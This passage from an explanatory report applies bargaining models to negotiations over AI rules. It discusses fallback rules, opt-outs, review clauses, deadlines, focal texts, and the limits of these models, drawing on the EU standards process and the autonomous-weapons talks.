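Enforcement remains a problem after the parties agree, because each may still want to break the rule they all accepted, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario. A unique bargaining outcome therefore doesn't imply that the parties will comply.

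### What negotiators can change

When a party likes the status quo, changing what happens after a refusal can matter more than changing who has the right to propose. In the earlier example with ideal rules of 0, 0.5 and 1, lowering party 1's payoff without a rule from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the average agreed rule from 0.067 to 0.267. If party 1 keeps its payoff of 0.9 but loses its right to propose, the average rises only to 0.1, because party 1 can still refuse anything stricter.

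Common specifications work this way for EU standards. A credible prospect of legislation could have the same effect on developers, who may accept a stricter voluntary standard if they expect the law to be stricter still.

A fallback that some party likes can become the final rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building devices into AI chips that could check or enforce agreed rules. Its appendix on updating those rules covers consensus among approvers, limited lifetimes for updates, and a baseline set of rules as a fallback. If every approver must consent to an update, and the baseline returns when an update expires, an approver that likes the baseline best can bring it back by refusing to approve another update. The most important negotiation would then be over the baseline.

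**Opt-outs.** Letting a reluctant party stay out removes its reason to block a rule, but it also reduces what the rule achieves. Suppose that in the same example, parties 2 and 3 make a rule without party 1. They settle on 0.75 on average, and each gets 0.75 minus a loss k because party 1 isn't covered. Under the common rule of 0.067, party 2 gets 0.567 and party 3 gets 0.067. Party 2 therefore prefers the separate rule only if k is below 0.183, while party 3 prefers it if k is below 0.683. As k rises, party 2, the moderate, is the first to prefer the common rule. The loss may be small for a reporting format and large for weapons that the outside party could use against the others.

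The effect of a review clause depends on what happens when the rule's term ends. In the last row of the war-of-attrition table, the rule expires after five years, and the first agreement comes after 1.1 years, compared with five years for a permanent rule. But the parties have to wait again after each expiry, and the total expected payoff is the same as with a permanent rule. Those who would suffer from having no rule in the first years may still prefer the clause. If the old rule instead stays in force until everyone agrees to replace it, the party that won the first time can refuse any change, so the clause does not shorten the wait.

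A known last round gives a unique prediction, but only if the talks really end there. Miettinen and Vanberg give the example of the World Trade Organization, whose members missed a December 2002 deadline for a decision on patent rules because one member blocked consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but the conference gave the experts two more years. A deadline is more credible when something happens automatically afterwards, such as the old rule lapsing or another body taking over the decision.

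**Focal proposals.** When several agreements are possible, a text that everyone already knows may determine which one the parties expect. Equal shares seemed to have this effect in laboratory experiments. The expert group's elements could have it in the weapons talks, since all the participating parties accepted them. The elements can't change the position of a state that prefers no binding rule at all. Their wording also reflects concessions to the states that were most willing to refuse, so using them as a focal text may carry the effects of those vetoes into the next negotiation.

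### Where the models fall short

Nearly all of these models assume that each party knows what the others want. At the November conference, even the positions of major states were hard to read. China had abstained in October, but RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states supporting or open to a new protocol, and the Straits Times quotes the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde on its "carefully cultivated ambiguity". If a party's limits are private, others may refuse its offers to find out how far it will go, and it has a reason to appear tougher than it is.

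Adding parties that might be obstinate to the theory is difficult when there are many parties. Miettinen and Vanberg explain that each party must then track its beliefs about every other party and update them after each proposal and refusal. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of parties. They cite one exception, a 2021 study by Ma of three parties under majority rule. In the efficient equilibrium that Ma finds, being more likely to be obstinate doesn't always help a party.

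The parties may not know their own payoffs either. A strict limit on AI models could hurt a party very little or a great deal, depending on how the technology develops, and a government may not know whether it will be ahead or behind when the rule takes effect. Miettinen and Vanberg mention a 2006 result by Ali that parties who remain too optimistic about their future position may delay under unanimity, even though the same optimism need not cause delay between two parties. Competing AI developers that each expect to lead in a year could hold out for this reason.

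States and companies also contain groups with different aims. A defence ministry and a foreign ministry may want different things from a weapons rule, and the national bodies in the EU committee represent companies, researchers and public interests. Miettinen and Vanberg quote the political scientist Robert Putnam, who warned in 1988 that rallying support at home for a tough position can make it harder to ratify a compromise later. They also cite a 2005 finding by Manzini and Mariotti that an alliance sends a more aggressive delegate to two-sided talks when it chooses the delegate by unanimity than when it chooses by majority. A bloc's internal voting rule can therefore affect its demands in the wider negotiation, but the models would treat the bloc as one party with fixed preferences.
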